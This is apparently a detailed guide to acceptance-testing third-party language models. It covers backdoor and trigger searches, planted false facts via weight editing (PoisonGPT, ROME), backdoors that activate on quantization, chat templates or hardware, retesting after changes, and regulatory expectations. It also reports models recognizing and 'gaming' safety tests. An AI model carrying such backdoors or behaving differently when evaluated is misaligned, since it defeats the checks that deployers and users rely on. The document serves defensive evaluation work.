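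*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. A tester using this method would have to check any trigger the model outputs, because a clean model given the same training might learn to output a false one.

### Combining the methods

A scanner that combines several signals can still raise false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes one that uses weight differences, a search for triggers, activation probes and a check of the outputs. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A company that rejected the suspicious models would have had no models left to use, and accepting them would have let one backdoored model through.

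A more practical approach is to pool candidate triggers from several methods. The invoicing company has the weights and the base model, so it could collect strings from the leaked text, words from the weight and output comparisons, and topics from activation matching. It would then add each candidate to a few dozen of its own tasks, run them on both the suspect model and the base model, and record every tool call and network connection. If a candidate changes only the suspect model's behavior, and does so again on new tasks, the company has strong grounds for rejecting the model. If no candidate has any effect, the company has ruled out the backdoors that these methods are good at finding, which may not include one tied to an account number.

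| Method | Access needed | Triggers it suits | Triggers it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Full weights | Fixed strings, especially with a fixed payload | Topics, tones and strings the model didn't memorize |
| Token look-up | API that allows millions of requests, and a known payload | Single tokens and well-known names | Longer strings that nobody has put on the list |
| Self-feeding | API, text only | Subjects that dominated the fine-tuning data | Rare strings and subjects |
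| Activation matching | Full weights and a related clean model | Topics and tones | Arbitrary strings and passwords |
| Output comparison | All token scores from the model and its base | Strings or topics, if the payload affects ordinary text slightly | Those of backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text |
| Weight comparison | Full weights and the exact base | Strings or topics, if the payload has typical words | Those of backdoors in disguised weights, and perhaps those with few poisoned examples |
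| Activation probe | Internal activations while the model runs | Any trigger that appears in the input | Any trigger that doesn't appear during the test |
| Auditing agent | API, or full weights for internal tools | Topics and situations that the agent thinks of trying | Arbitrary strings |

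## Weight edits too small for benchmarks to show

A model with an edited fact, such as the false recommendation of a PDF library described earlier, may have no trigger for those searches to find. Ordinary tests miss a dormant backdoor because testers don't know its trigger. Testers could ask about an edited fact directly if they thought of it, but general tests rarely include the question.

Developers edit models for good reasons, such as updating the name of a country's leader without retraining. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the same methods are useful to attackers, because the software is easy to get, many edits need only one example, and the rest of the model usually keeps working. Some edits have ruined a model completely, but they point out that later versions of the methods fixed much of this. An edit can also plant a backdoor that activates on a trigger,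 and this backdoor is as hard to find as any other.

### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* describes the best-known example, from 2023, in which their company, Mithril Security, edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, who was the first person in space but never went to the moon. It answered other questions normally.

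Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real group's name, EleutherAI. On the model's page, the company warned that it was not the real group and that the model was only for research, but it did not disclose the false fact, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

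The original and edited models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, the toxic language test. ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space history, so this result shows only that the edit did little general damage. Mithril had a commercial interest in the warning because it was developing a tool for proving where a model came from.

A careful buyer could have caught this copy by comparing its weights with EleutherAI's, without prompting the model. The repository carried the original model's name, so the weights should have been identical.

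### What later studies found

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes planting false medical claims by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested 1,025 such claims, and the models often repeated them even when the question was reworded. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. But the damage was easy to measure with questions on the right subjects. When the researchers planted false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Llama 3 model changed 36% of its answers to those questions.

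Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *EditRisk-Bench*. They used ROME, a common editing method, to plant misinformation, bias or unsafe answers in another Llama 3 model. Its scores on four general tests changed by between −1.3 and +2.9 percentage points. In a separate experiment on three models, they asked questions whose answers the edits should not have changed, and the models kept their original answers only 41% to 50% of the time. The side effects were probably concentrated in questions closely related to the altered facts, and a general test has few of these. Youssef and colleagues report that most editing methods are much better at leaving unrelated facts unchanged, so a tester can't count on finding side effects.

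In the most recent study, Liu, Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University (*Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, 2026) screened 18 edited copies of three small models. Each edit planted a trigger that made the model label positive reviews as negative, and the triggers worked 99.2% of the time. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 percentage points, or about four of the 6,026 questions, and perplexity rose by 0.43%. Mathematics scores fell by 0.9 or 1.7 points, depending on how strictly the grader treated formatting. The mathematics test had only 512 problems, so a buyer who saw a drop of that size in one model would probably attribute it to noise.

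### How an average hides an edit

A benchmark score depends only on the difference between the answers a model gains and those it loses:

change in score = (answers gained − answers lost) / number of questions

If an edit changes one answer from right to wrong in a 10,000-question test, the score falls by 0.01 percentage points. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points, or 40 times as large. Counting changed answers on a general test doesn't help either, because at the rate Kübler and colleagues found, rerunning an unmodified model would change about 130 answers, and the edit would add one more.

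An edit can also change many answers without changing the score, if it corrects as many answers as it breaks. Suppose the invoicing company uses both its candidate model and the base model to sort 2,000 invoices into genuine and forged. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Base model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoices accepted | 50 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Genuine invoices rejected | 90 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
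| Overall accuracy | 93% | 93% |

The candidate lets through 60% more forgeries, but its accuracy is the same. McNemar's test also misses the difference if it pools all the invoices. Suppose the models disagree on 40 forged invoices, with the candidate wrong on 35, and on 40 genuine ones, with the candidate wrong on 5. Each model is then right on 40 of the 80 disagreements, so the pooled test finds no difference. On the forged invoices alone, a split of 35 to 5 or worse would occur by chance about once in 1.4 million tries.

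Liu and colleagues found that smaller errors in their edited Llama models cancelled out in the overall accuracy score. On one set of about 4,000 reviews without the trigger, an average of 46.5 labels changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.09 percentage points. The error rate rose by 0.73 points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones. They recommend reporting errors separately for each class and testing on varied kinds of text.

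### Comparing answers one by one

The company can run its candidate and the trusted base model on the same questions and list every answer that changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposes counting "flips", meaning answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which matter when looking for edits. For example, if the base model recommends an outdated PDF library and the candidate recommends a malicious one, the count misses the dangerous change because both answers are wrong.

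Ordinary updates also change many answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, ten times each. The newer model scored only 1.6 points higher, but it did reliably better on 11% of the questions and reliably worse on 10%. Single runs at temperature zero missed 42% of these reliable changes, and 25% of the changes they showed were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for fairly reliable results.

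A changed answer is therefore worth reading but doesn't prove that there was an edit. If 400 answers changed on a general test, most of the changes would be harmless effects of fine-tuning. The company could sort them by subject and begin with those where a false answer would benefit somebody. It can't safely shorten the test by predicting which answers will change for the worse, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that works everywhere.

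Another language model could read the two sets of answers and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that this worked about as well as a more complex method that examines a model's internal features. Both methods look for systematic differences, such as a change of tone, so they may well overlook one altered fact.

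### Questions about likely targets

A better use of the same effort is to write questions about facts that an attacker would want to change. Han and colleagues suggest that a drug company might want a model to favor its own product. The invoicing company's list might begin like this:

| Subject | Question | Who would gain from a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software libraries | Which library should I use to read PDF invoices? | Whoever publishes a malicious imitation |
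| Official websites | Where do I pay my sales tax online? | Whoever runs a fake payment page |
| Fraud checks | Should I phone a supplier who emails new bank details? | Anyone who sends forged invoices |
| Competing products | Which invoicing programs have had data leaks? | A competitor |

With 500 such facts and six questions about each, each run requires 3,000 answers. Two of the six questions could be direct, two could use other names or wording, and two could require a further step of reasoning. In Mao and colleagues' experiments with ROME, direct questions produced the planted answer 87% to 99% of the time, so one direct question would usually reveal the edit if the altered fact were on the list. Related questions, such as those using another name for the subject, produced it 54% to 58% of the time.

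Multi-step questions can reveal an edit even without a base model to compare against. The models edited with ROME repeated the planted fact in at least 86% of direct questions but gave a final answer consistent with it in only 18% to 24% of multi-step questions. For example, a model edited to name Gagarin as the first man on the moon may still say that the first person to walk there was American. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) suggest in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that this happens because edits suppress the old knowledge without overwriting it, leaving related facts unchanged. Unedited small models also contradict themselves, so a contradiction is only a reason to check the fact elsewhere.

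An edited model's original answer can often still be recovered. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered 80% of the original facts by changing only the model's input. The method has to be trained first, and the tester still has to ask about the right fact. It could help confirm a suspicion, but checking a reference book would often be faster.

None of these questions helps if the altered fact isn't on the list, and an attacker will look for one that isn't.

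### Finding the changed weights

Comparing a model's weights with the base model's can reveal an edit even if testers don't know what topic it affects. If the uploader claims to have changed nothing, every tensor (a block of numbers within the weights) should match, and a single altered tensor is strong evidence of tampering.

Testers can't compare a model's weights with a trusted base if the original is no longer available or the developer never released it. They can still look for odd values within each tensor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, describes checking the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the weights. But normal values vary widely between tensors, and a small edit need not produce an extreme one. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), a method for detecting backdoors worked perfectly on five models when the researchers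 subtracted the base model's weights. Without the subtraction, it still worked perfectly on two of them but did no better than chance on another.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a program to work out the planted answer from the edited tensor alone, without the original weights. It was right between 88% and nearly 100% of the time on four models. They trained it on 600 known edits for each model and tested it mainly on closely related editing methods. Each test model had one altered fact and no other changes, so the result doesn't show that the program would work on a fine-tuned model. Mao and colleagues found that a different kind of detector, which uses a model's outputs and internal activity, generalized poorly to editing methods it hadn't been trained on.

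A legitimate fine-tune causes a different problem. ROME changes at most 1% of a model's weights, but full fine-tuning can change all of them, so every tensor differs from the base and a list of changed tensors is useless. Measuring the size of each change may not help either. Suppose fine-tuning has changed a tensor by 1% of its size and an edit has changed it by another 0.3%. The two changes usually point in almost unrelated directions, so together they come to:

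√(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04%

If fine-tuning has changed the other tensors by 0.8% to 1.2%, an edited tensor that changed by a similar amount looks normal. *Position*, by Youssef and colleagues, warns of this case, giving the example of a model that does summarize news better but also contains a political edit. Hugging Face and similar sites don't check whether a model has been changed in ways other than the training its uploader describes.

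Other fine-tunes of the same base model can show what normal changes look like. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's response to each token. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, so most of what it measured had nothing to do with tampering. After Khilar corrected for this with a handful of clean fine-tunes, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The models were small, however, and an attacker who trained against the measurement could evade it without weakening the backdoor. Nobody has shown that the same correction would reveal a single edited fact.

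If the volunteers have published their training data, the invoicing company could download the laboratory's original model and repeat the fine-tuning itself. Its copy would then contain no edit made by the volunteers. The company would still have to check the data, because a model can also learn a false fact from ordinary training examples.

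## When the tested model differs from the one that runs

Suppose the invoicing company accepts a model after all these checks. Before launch, an engineer compresses it to fit a cheaper graphics card, moves it to faster serving software and adds a sentence to the system prompt. The company has not tested the version its customers will use.

A test result applies directly to one combination of weights, numerical precision, chat template, system prompt, inference engine (the software that runs the model) and hardware. If any of these changes, the old result is only indirect evidence about the new combination. Testers should test the version that will run in the product and record the whole combination with the results. Published evaluations often omit it. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) examined 2,257 research papers that ran open-weight models locally and came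 without code, and found that only 36% named the engine.

### Testing one copy and deploying another

Laboratories usually release full-precision weights, and community members make the compressed files that people actually run (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights and chat template into one file.

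A company can easily test the laboratory's release and then install a compressed copy from an unknown uploader. In that case, it hasn't tested the weights or the template that its customers will use. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "validation-deployment gap". The company can close the gap by choosing the compressed file first and testing that file. It can also compress the tested release itself to avoid relying on the uploader, but it still needs to test the copy because compression can change the model's behavior.

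### Quantization

Compressed copies usually keep most of their accuracy. In *ACE-Compression* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 79.3% at 16 bits and about 78% with each of three 4-bit methods.

Compression's effect on refusals is less predictable. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six models with less compressed versions. In nine of the copies, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of answer quality held steady or rose. A company that tested only quality would probably have accepted all nine. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) found a similar pattern in a Qwen model, which at 4 bits lost less than 2% of its score on medical exam questions but 17.8% of its refusals of harmful medical requests.

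Compression can also make a model less likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. A 4-bit Qwen model became more likely to continue a harmful answer when Kaya supplied the first few words. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, had no significant effect on either model, so the number of bits alone does not predict how behavior will change. Kaya recommends testing every compressed copy against its original.

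A very small test will find a broken copy of a model. *Offline AI Modules* (2026) uses 20 short prompts, a comparison with the full-precision model's answers, and perplexity. But perplexity misses narrower damage. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), perplexity rose about 2,400-fold in one unusable copy, but no threshold identified the copies that could still write rare words after losing the ability to define them.

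Detecting a change in refusals takes more prompts. The 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Kaya's Llama model got different verdicts on 67 of 400 jailbreak prompts, or 17%. At that rate of disagreement, the formula for paired comparisons gives:

smallest change a test will usually detect = 2.8 × √(0.17 / n)

This is about 6 points with 400 prompts and 9 points with 150, so a reasonable retest for a 4-bit copy uses at least 400 harmful prompts and all the task questions from the original test.

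An 8-bit copy normally needs less retesting. Kaya found no significant change in refusals at 8 bits, and scores on Twagirayezu and Mitra's multiple-choice tests fell by at most 1.9%. But these results cover only accidental damage. Researchers have also built models that behave well until someone compresses them. One in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time at 8 bits. Egashira, Staab and colleagues extended the finding to GGUF files in *Mind the Gap* (2025). If the company doesn't trust whoever trained the model, it should repeat its code-security tests and trigger searches on the compressed copy, even at 8 bits.

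### Further fine-tuning and merging

Further training can change any behavior, and even a small dataset can cause a large change. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites several studies in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety.

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can prepare a model that passes safety tests when downloaded but misbehaves after its new owner trains it on harmless data. The retest is therefore necessary even when the training data is harmless.

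After fine-tuning, the company should repeat all its automated tests. These should include more than one set of harmful requests, because Seth and colleagues consider a single safety benchmark unreliable. If the training data included customers' records, the company also needs to test whether the new model repeats those records to other customers, which the original model didn't require. The red-team pass can be shorter than the first one, since many of the old attacks are worth rerunning.

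A merged model needs the full acceptance test because it can lose safeguards that its parent models had. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, also showed that a backdoor can stay dormant in one model and become active only after a merge. They urge developers to audit models before and after merging.

### A new template, engine or type of hardware

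These changes leave the weights alone, so testers can often start with something quicker than a behavioral test.

A chat template is a short, human-readable program. Fogel and colleagues showed with 18 models that altering the template can plant a backdoor without changing the weights. Tests with sample conversations can miss the backdoor if none contains the trigger, so the company should compare the new template with the laboratory's version line by line and have someone explain every difference. Hugging Face's GGUF files came from about 180,000 repositories but contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so a template that appears nowhere else should be examined more closely. If the template now produces different text, a retest with a few hundred prompts covering tool calls, long conversations and refusals should be enough. A changed system prompt needs a similar retest.

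Changing the engine can substantially change a model's test results. When Pape and colleagues ran the same weights on six engines, a small reasoning model scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on school mathematics, while a larger Qwen model stayed within 0.1 points on the same test. Much of the small model's loss came from default settings. Ollama, the engine with the lowest score, added an extra marker to the start of the prompt and penalized repeated words by default. Switching off the penalty alone raised the score by 11.7 points.

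The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 points between engines. When the engine changes, testers should first check the exact tokens and settings that reach the model, then rerun the whole regression set and about 400 harmful prompts.

Different hardware mostly changes rounding, which can also affect answer length. Across the setups Yuan and colleagues compared, two reasoning models' answers to contest problems typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens, compared with 100 to 200 for two ordinary models. A model that stayed within its output limit on the test machine may therefore exceed it on another.

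To check for accidental differences, comparing token probabilities over a few thousand tokens and running a few hundred ordinary tasks is a proportionate retest. But *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) and *Weight2Shell* (CertiK, 2026) showed that a model can be made to behave well on one type of hardware and misbehave on another with exactly the same weights. If the company runs its original search for hidden behavior on the type of machine it will use in production, it can avoid a second search.

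### Silent updates behind an API

A hosting provider can make any of these changes without telling its customers. Pape and colleagues advise customers to record the date, the exact model name, all the settings and any system fingerprint (a code some providers return to identify the setup behind an answer). They also recommend repeating important tests and treating the results as valid only for the time of testing.

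Besides running its fixed prompts daily, the invoicing company could repeat an identity test of about 250 requests each week. If the fingerprint changes or either test shows a difference, the company should rerun the regression and refusal tests. The daily and weekly checks are small and would miss a change that affects one request in a thousand. If a provider offers dated versions, the company can stay on the one it tested and test the next before switching.

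### An example of a retest

Suppose the invoicing company has tested a 16-bit model in full. It then trains the model on 8,000 of its own support conversations and compresses the result to 4 bits. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Check | Original test | Retest of the final 4-bit copy | Reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt format and tool calls | 200 prompts | The same 200 | Conversion may have changed the template |
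| Task accuracy | 3,000 questions | The same 3,000 | Detects a loss of about 1.6 points if 10% of results differ |
| Refusals | 500 harmful and 250 harmless prompts | The same 750 | Training and compression can both change refusals |
| Leaks between customers | 1,000 prompts | 3,000 new prompts | The model has now seen customers' data |
| Code security by customer | 75 tasks, 3,000 programs | 30 tasks, 1,200 programs | Detects a rise of about 16 points instead of 10 |
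| Dates, customers, tools and other conditions | 279 setups, three tasks each | All of them | Either change could bring out hidden behavior |
| Red-team pass | Five days | One day, plus all saved attacks | Most of the product is unchanged |

The company tests the final copy and compares it with the 16-bit model that passed. Testing the effects of training and compression separately could miss a combined drop in the refusal rate that exceeds the company's limit. If the limit is 5 points, two 3-point drops would each pass but total 6 points.

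The company should also keep a 16-bit copy of the fine-tuned model to help explain a failure. For example, if the original model refused 44 of 50 invoice-fraud requests and the final copy refuses 30, the testers run the same 50 requests on the 16-bit fine-tune. If it refuses about 30, the fine-tuning probably caused the loss, and the company needs different data or extra safety examples. If it refuses about 44, compression is the likelier cause, and the company can try 8 bits or another 4-bit format. Either way, the company has to test the repaired copy.

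### The cost of retesting

Engineers may object that nobody can repeat a full acceptance test after every change. Serving software changes often, and a team that waits a week for each approval may delay security fixes or start skipping the tests.

The objection is strongest for the work that people do. The automated part of this retest produces about 9,000 answers averaging 500 tokens each, or 4.5 million tokens, which a server producing 1,000 tokens a second would finish in 75 minutes. Running the generated programs takes longer but needs little attention. People need ten hours to read 300 flagged answers at two minutes each, and at least a day for the red-team pass. The company can therefore run the automated part after every change and reserve most of the human work for new weights and for results that have changed.

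It can also make several changes together and test once. If something fails, the testers have to separate the changes to find the cause, but this usually takes less work than fully testing each change.

Screening can also save work. Kadadekar devised a test that measures how much the wording of a compressed copy's refusals has changed, including how they begin and how long they are. It cleared 23 of 45 copies and flagged the other 22 for full safety testing, including all ten with a serious hidden loss of refusals. But Kadadekar calibrated the test on those same 45 copies, and with only ten serious cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 72%. It would also need recalibrating for another setup. Planted behavior would still require a separate search, because it need not affect how a model words its refusals.

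Small retests can also miss a gradual decline when a model changes often. Five updates that each lower the refusal rate by 2 points would all pass a 3-point limit if each were compared with the version before it, although the total drop is 10 points. The company should instead compare every update with the version that last passed the full test. If it can't afford to retest an optional change, such as a move to a cheaper graphics card, it can keep running the version it tested.

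## What regulators and standards bodies expect

Most official texts on testing third-party models are guidance or voluntary standards. The European Union's AI Act is the main exception, but its testing duties for anyone building on third-party models cover only high-risk systems and don't start until December 2027. As of December 2026, none of the main texts legally requires the invoicing company to run an acceptance test on its support assistant. A bank or public agency that buys the software may still require one by contract.

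### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A laboratory that trains a general-purpose model is the provider of that model, and a company that builds a product on it and sells the product under its own name is the provider of the resulting system. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the laboratory keeps the duties for the model and the company takes on those for the system.

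The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that answers questions about invoicing software normally isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if the company added a feature that decided which individuals could get credit.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before sale or first use, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures, "where appropriate", to prevent and detect data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with the pre-trained components used in a system). Neither article sets a minimum score. Both apply to the finished system, so a good result for the third-party model alone is not enough.

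These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in other products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gives the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement.

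Some transparency duties already apply. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the delay doesn't cover systems that interact directly with people, so the invoicing assistant must make clear that it is an AI. Since December 2, 2026, providers of older systems that generate text, images or sound have also had to mark the output as artificial. A company can meet both duties without testing the model for weak safeguards or hidden behavior.

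### What suppliers must disclose, and who counts as one

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats, licence and training data. It doesn't have to include safety test results. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate and adversarially test them, but the Act doesn't require them to give buyers the full results.

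Laboratories that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to give buyers this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that downloads an open-weight model may therefore be entitled to less information than one that pays to use a closed model, though it can run more tests itself.

For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers covering the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a company that only downloads a model's weights would get such an agreement.

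A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider of the model itself. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025), which are not legally binding, set a threshold for this. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it applies only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common approximation for that computing power, in arithmetic operations, is:

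operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Suppose the invoicing company's candidate has 14 billion parameters and the laboratory trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold, which is a third of this, is 4.2 × 10^23. If the volunteers then trained the model on 50,000 support conversations of 1,000 tokens each, they used 4.2 × 10^18 operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

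Someone who can't find or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Even the lower threshold is about 8,000 times the number of operations used in the volunteers' fine-tune.

Even a company that modifies a model enough to cross the threshold has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Under the guidelines, the original laboratory never creates a new model by fine-tuning its own, no matter how much computing power it uses.

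The compute threshold spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing power has little to do with how much a fine-tune changes a model's safety. In some experiments, about 100 harmless training examples were enough to weaken safeguards severely. The laboratory's documentation describes the original model, and the volunteers who fine-tuned it don't have to document their changes. The company therefore has no legal right to information about those changes, which are the part of its candidate model that most needs testing.

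### US guidance on models that banks buy

For fifteen years, US banks followed guidance called SR 11-7, which advised them to get test results from vendors and still validate their own use of the product. In April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same guidance to national banks, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* announced it to the institutions the FDIC supervises.

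The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover language models. Banks must still decide what controls these tools need. The accounting firm KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

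The method would still suit a language model. The guidance recommends that banks:

- validate a model before first use, or limit its use and monitor it more closely if an urgent need means they can't wait
- understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code or data secret
- compare the model's outputs with what really happened, and go on doing so after launch
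- document and evaluate any changes made to adapt the model to their business.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. At the invoicing company, the engineer who found the candidate model on Hugging Face shouldn't decide alone whether it passes.

### Voluntary frameworks and standards

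NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organization that develops or uses AI. It recommends monitoring risks from third-party software and data, and including pre-trained models in regular maintenance. A companion document, the Generative AI Profile (2024), suggests assessing threats such as backdoors and compromised software components. It also suggests reassessing a third-party model after fine-tuning, or when an organization uses it for something the original tests didn't cover.

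The profile doesn't specify how to look for a backdoor or how much testing is enough. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for changes to the framework, mainly to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. These changes have little bearing on testing a third-party model.

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for what a company must do to claim compliance and "should" for recommendations. Developers and operators "shall" rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. If they choose a poorly documented model, they must assess the risk, add controls and be able to justify the choice. Operators must test the system before deployment, and the code recommends independent security testers. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

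The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on this code and then turned that specification into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The requirement to rerun evaluations would apply to the invoicing company's candidate even if the laboratory had published thorough results. But rerunning the same evaluations would not reveal a fault they cannot detect.

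ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. To meet it, a company must document how it verifies its AI systems and by what criteria. It also needs a process for checking that suppliers' products fit its own approach to responsible AI. An outside auditor can certify compliance, but the certificate covers the management system and doesn't mean that the auditor has tested any particular model. A customer can tell from the certificate that the company has a testing procedure, but not how good the procedure is.

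In a 2024 review of banks' practices, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, described "compensatory testing". When a supplier withholds information about a model, the bank runs its own tests of the model's robustness, stability and bias. The review sets out good practice and doesn't impose rules. In November 2025 the regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents, and took comments until the end of January 2026. Its guidelines are not law, but how well an institution follows them can affect the regulator's assessment of it.

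### Testing at the point of federal purchase

US government agencies can use a shared platform called USAi to try AI models before adopting them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, runs it. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June and that GSA aimed to add 16 more by the end of the year.

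NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announced an agreement to support this work. MeriTalk reports that CAISI, the center that tested DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, will select and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. ExecutiveGov says it will also help write guidelines for assessments before deployment and build tools to measure performance afterwards. GSA says the aim is clearer and more consistent ways to test AI before agencies use it in real settings.

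The agreement, announced in March 2026, is a memorandum of understanding between two public bodies, and it doesn't oblige a supplier to pass a test or an agency to reject a model that does badly. If the guidelines are published, they could still influence private buyers, because few companies can develop and check test methods as thoroughly as CAISI can. A shared method would also make results easier to compare than today's published attack success rates. GSA and CAISI would have good reason to keep some of the test prompts private, because developers could train on any that were published.

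### The congressional report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry covered the models' origin, data and training, and how companies acquire them. The committees studied three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming assistant Cursor. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the two committees reviewed company documents and internal evaluation records and received classified briefings.

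The report's fifth finding is that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes the public evidence:

- Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics.
- NIST and an American developer assessed that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks by itself.
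- Somebody reduced that model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

Only the coding research directly supports the finding about evaluations. It shows that a test can miss a difference if it never varies the customer, which a company can fix by running paired tests. Zhipu's hacking ability is a serious risk to the public, but evaluators measured it with capability tests, so evaluations didn't miss it. People have removed refusals from American models too, and a simple refusal test would reveal the change.

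Tests of whether models recognize that they are being evaluated support the finding better. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that a test scenario was probably fictional. Results from obviously artificial tests may therefore overstate how safely these models behave in use. The same applies to American models, so this isn't a reason to test only Chinese ones.

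The case studies are in some ways more useful than the finding. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A company that bought Cursor could not have learned this from the name Composer 2. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model within a larger system could take up to six months, which is a good reason to test before adoption. Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Even 1,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 240 failures a day at that volume.

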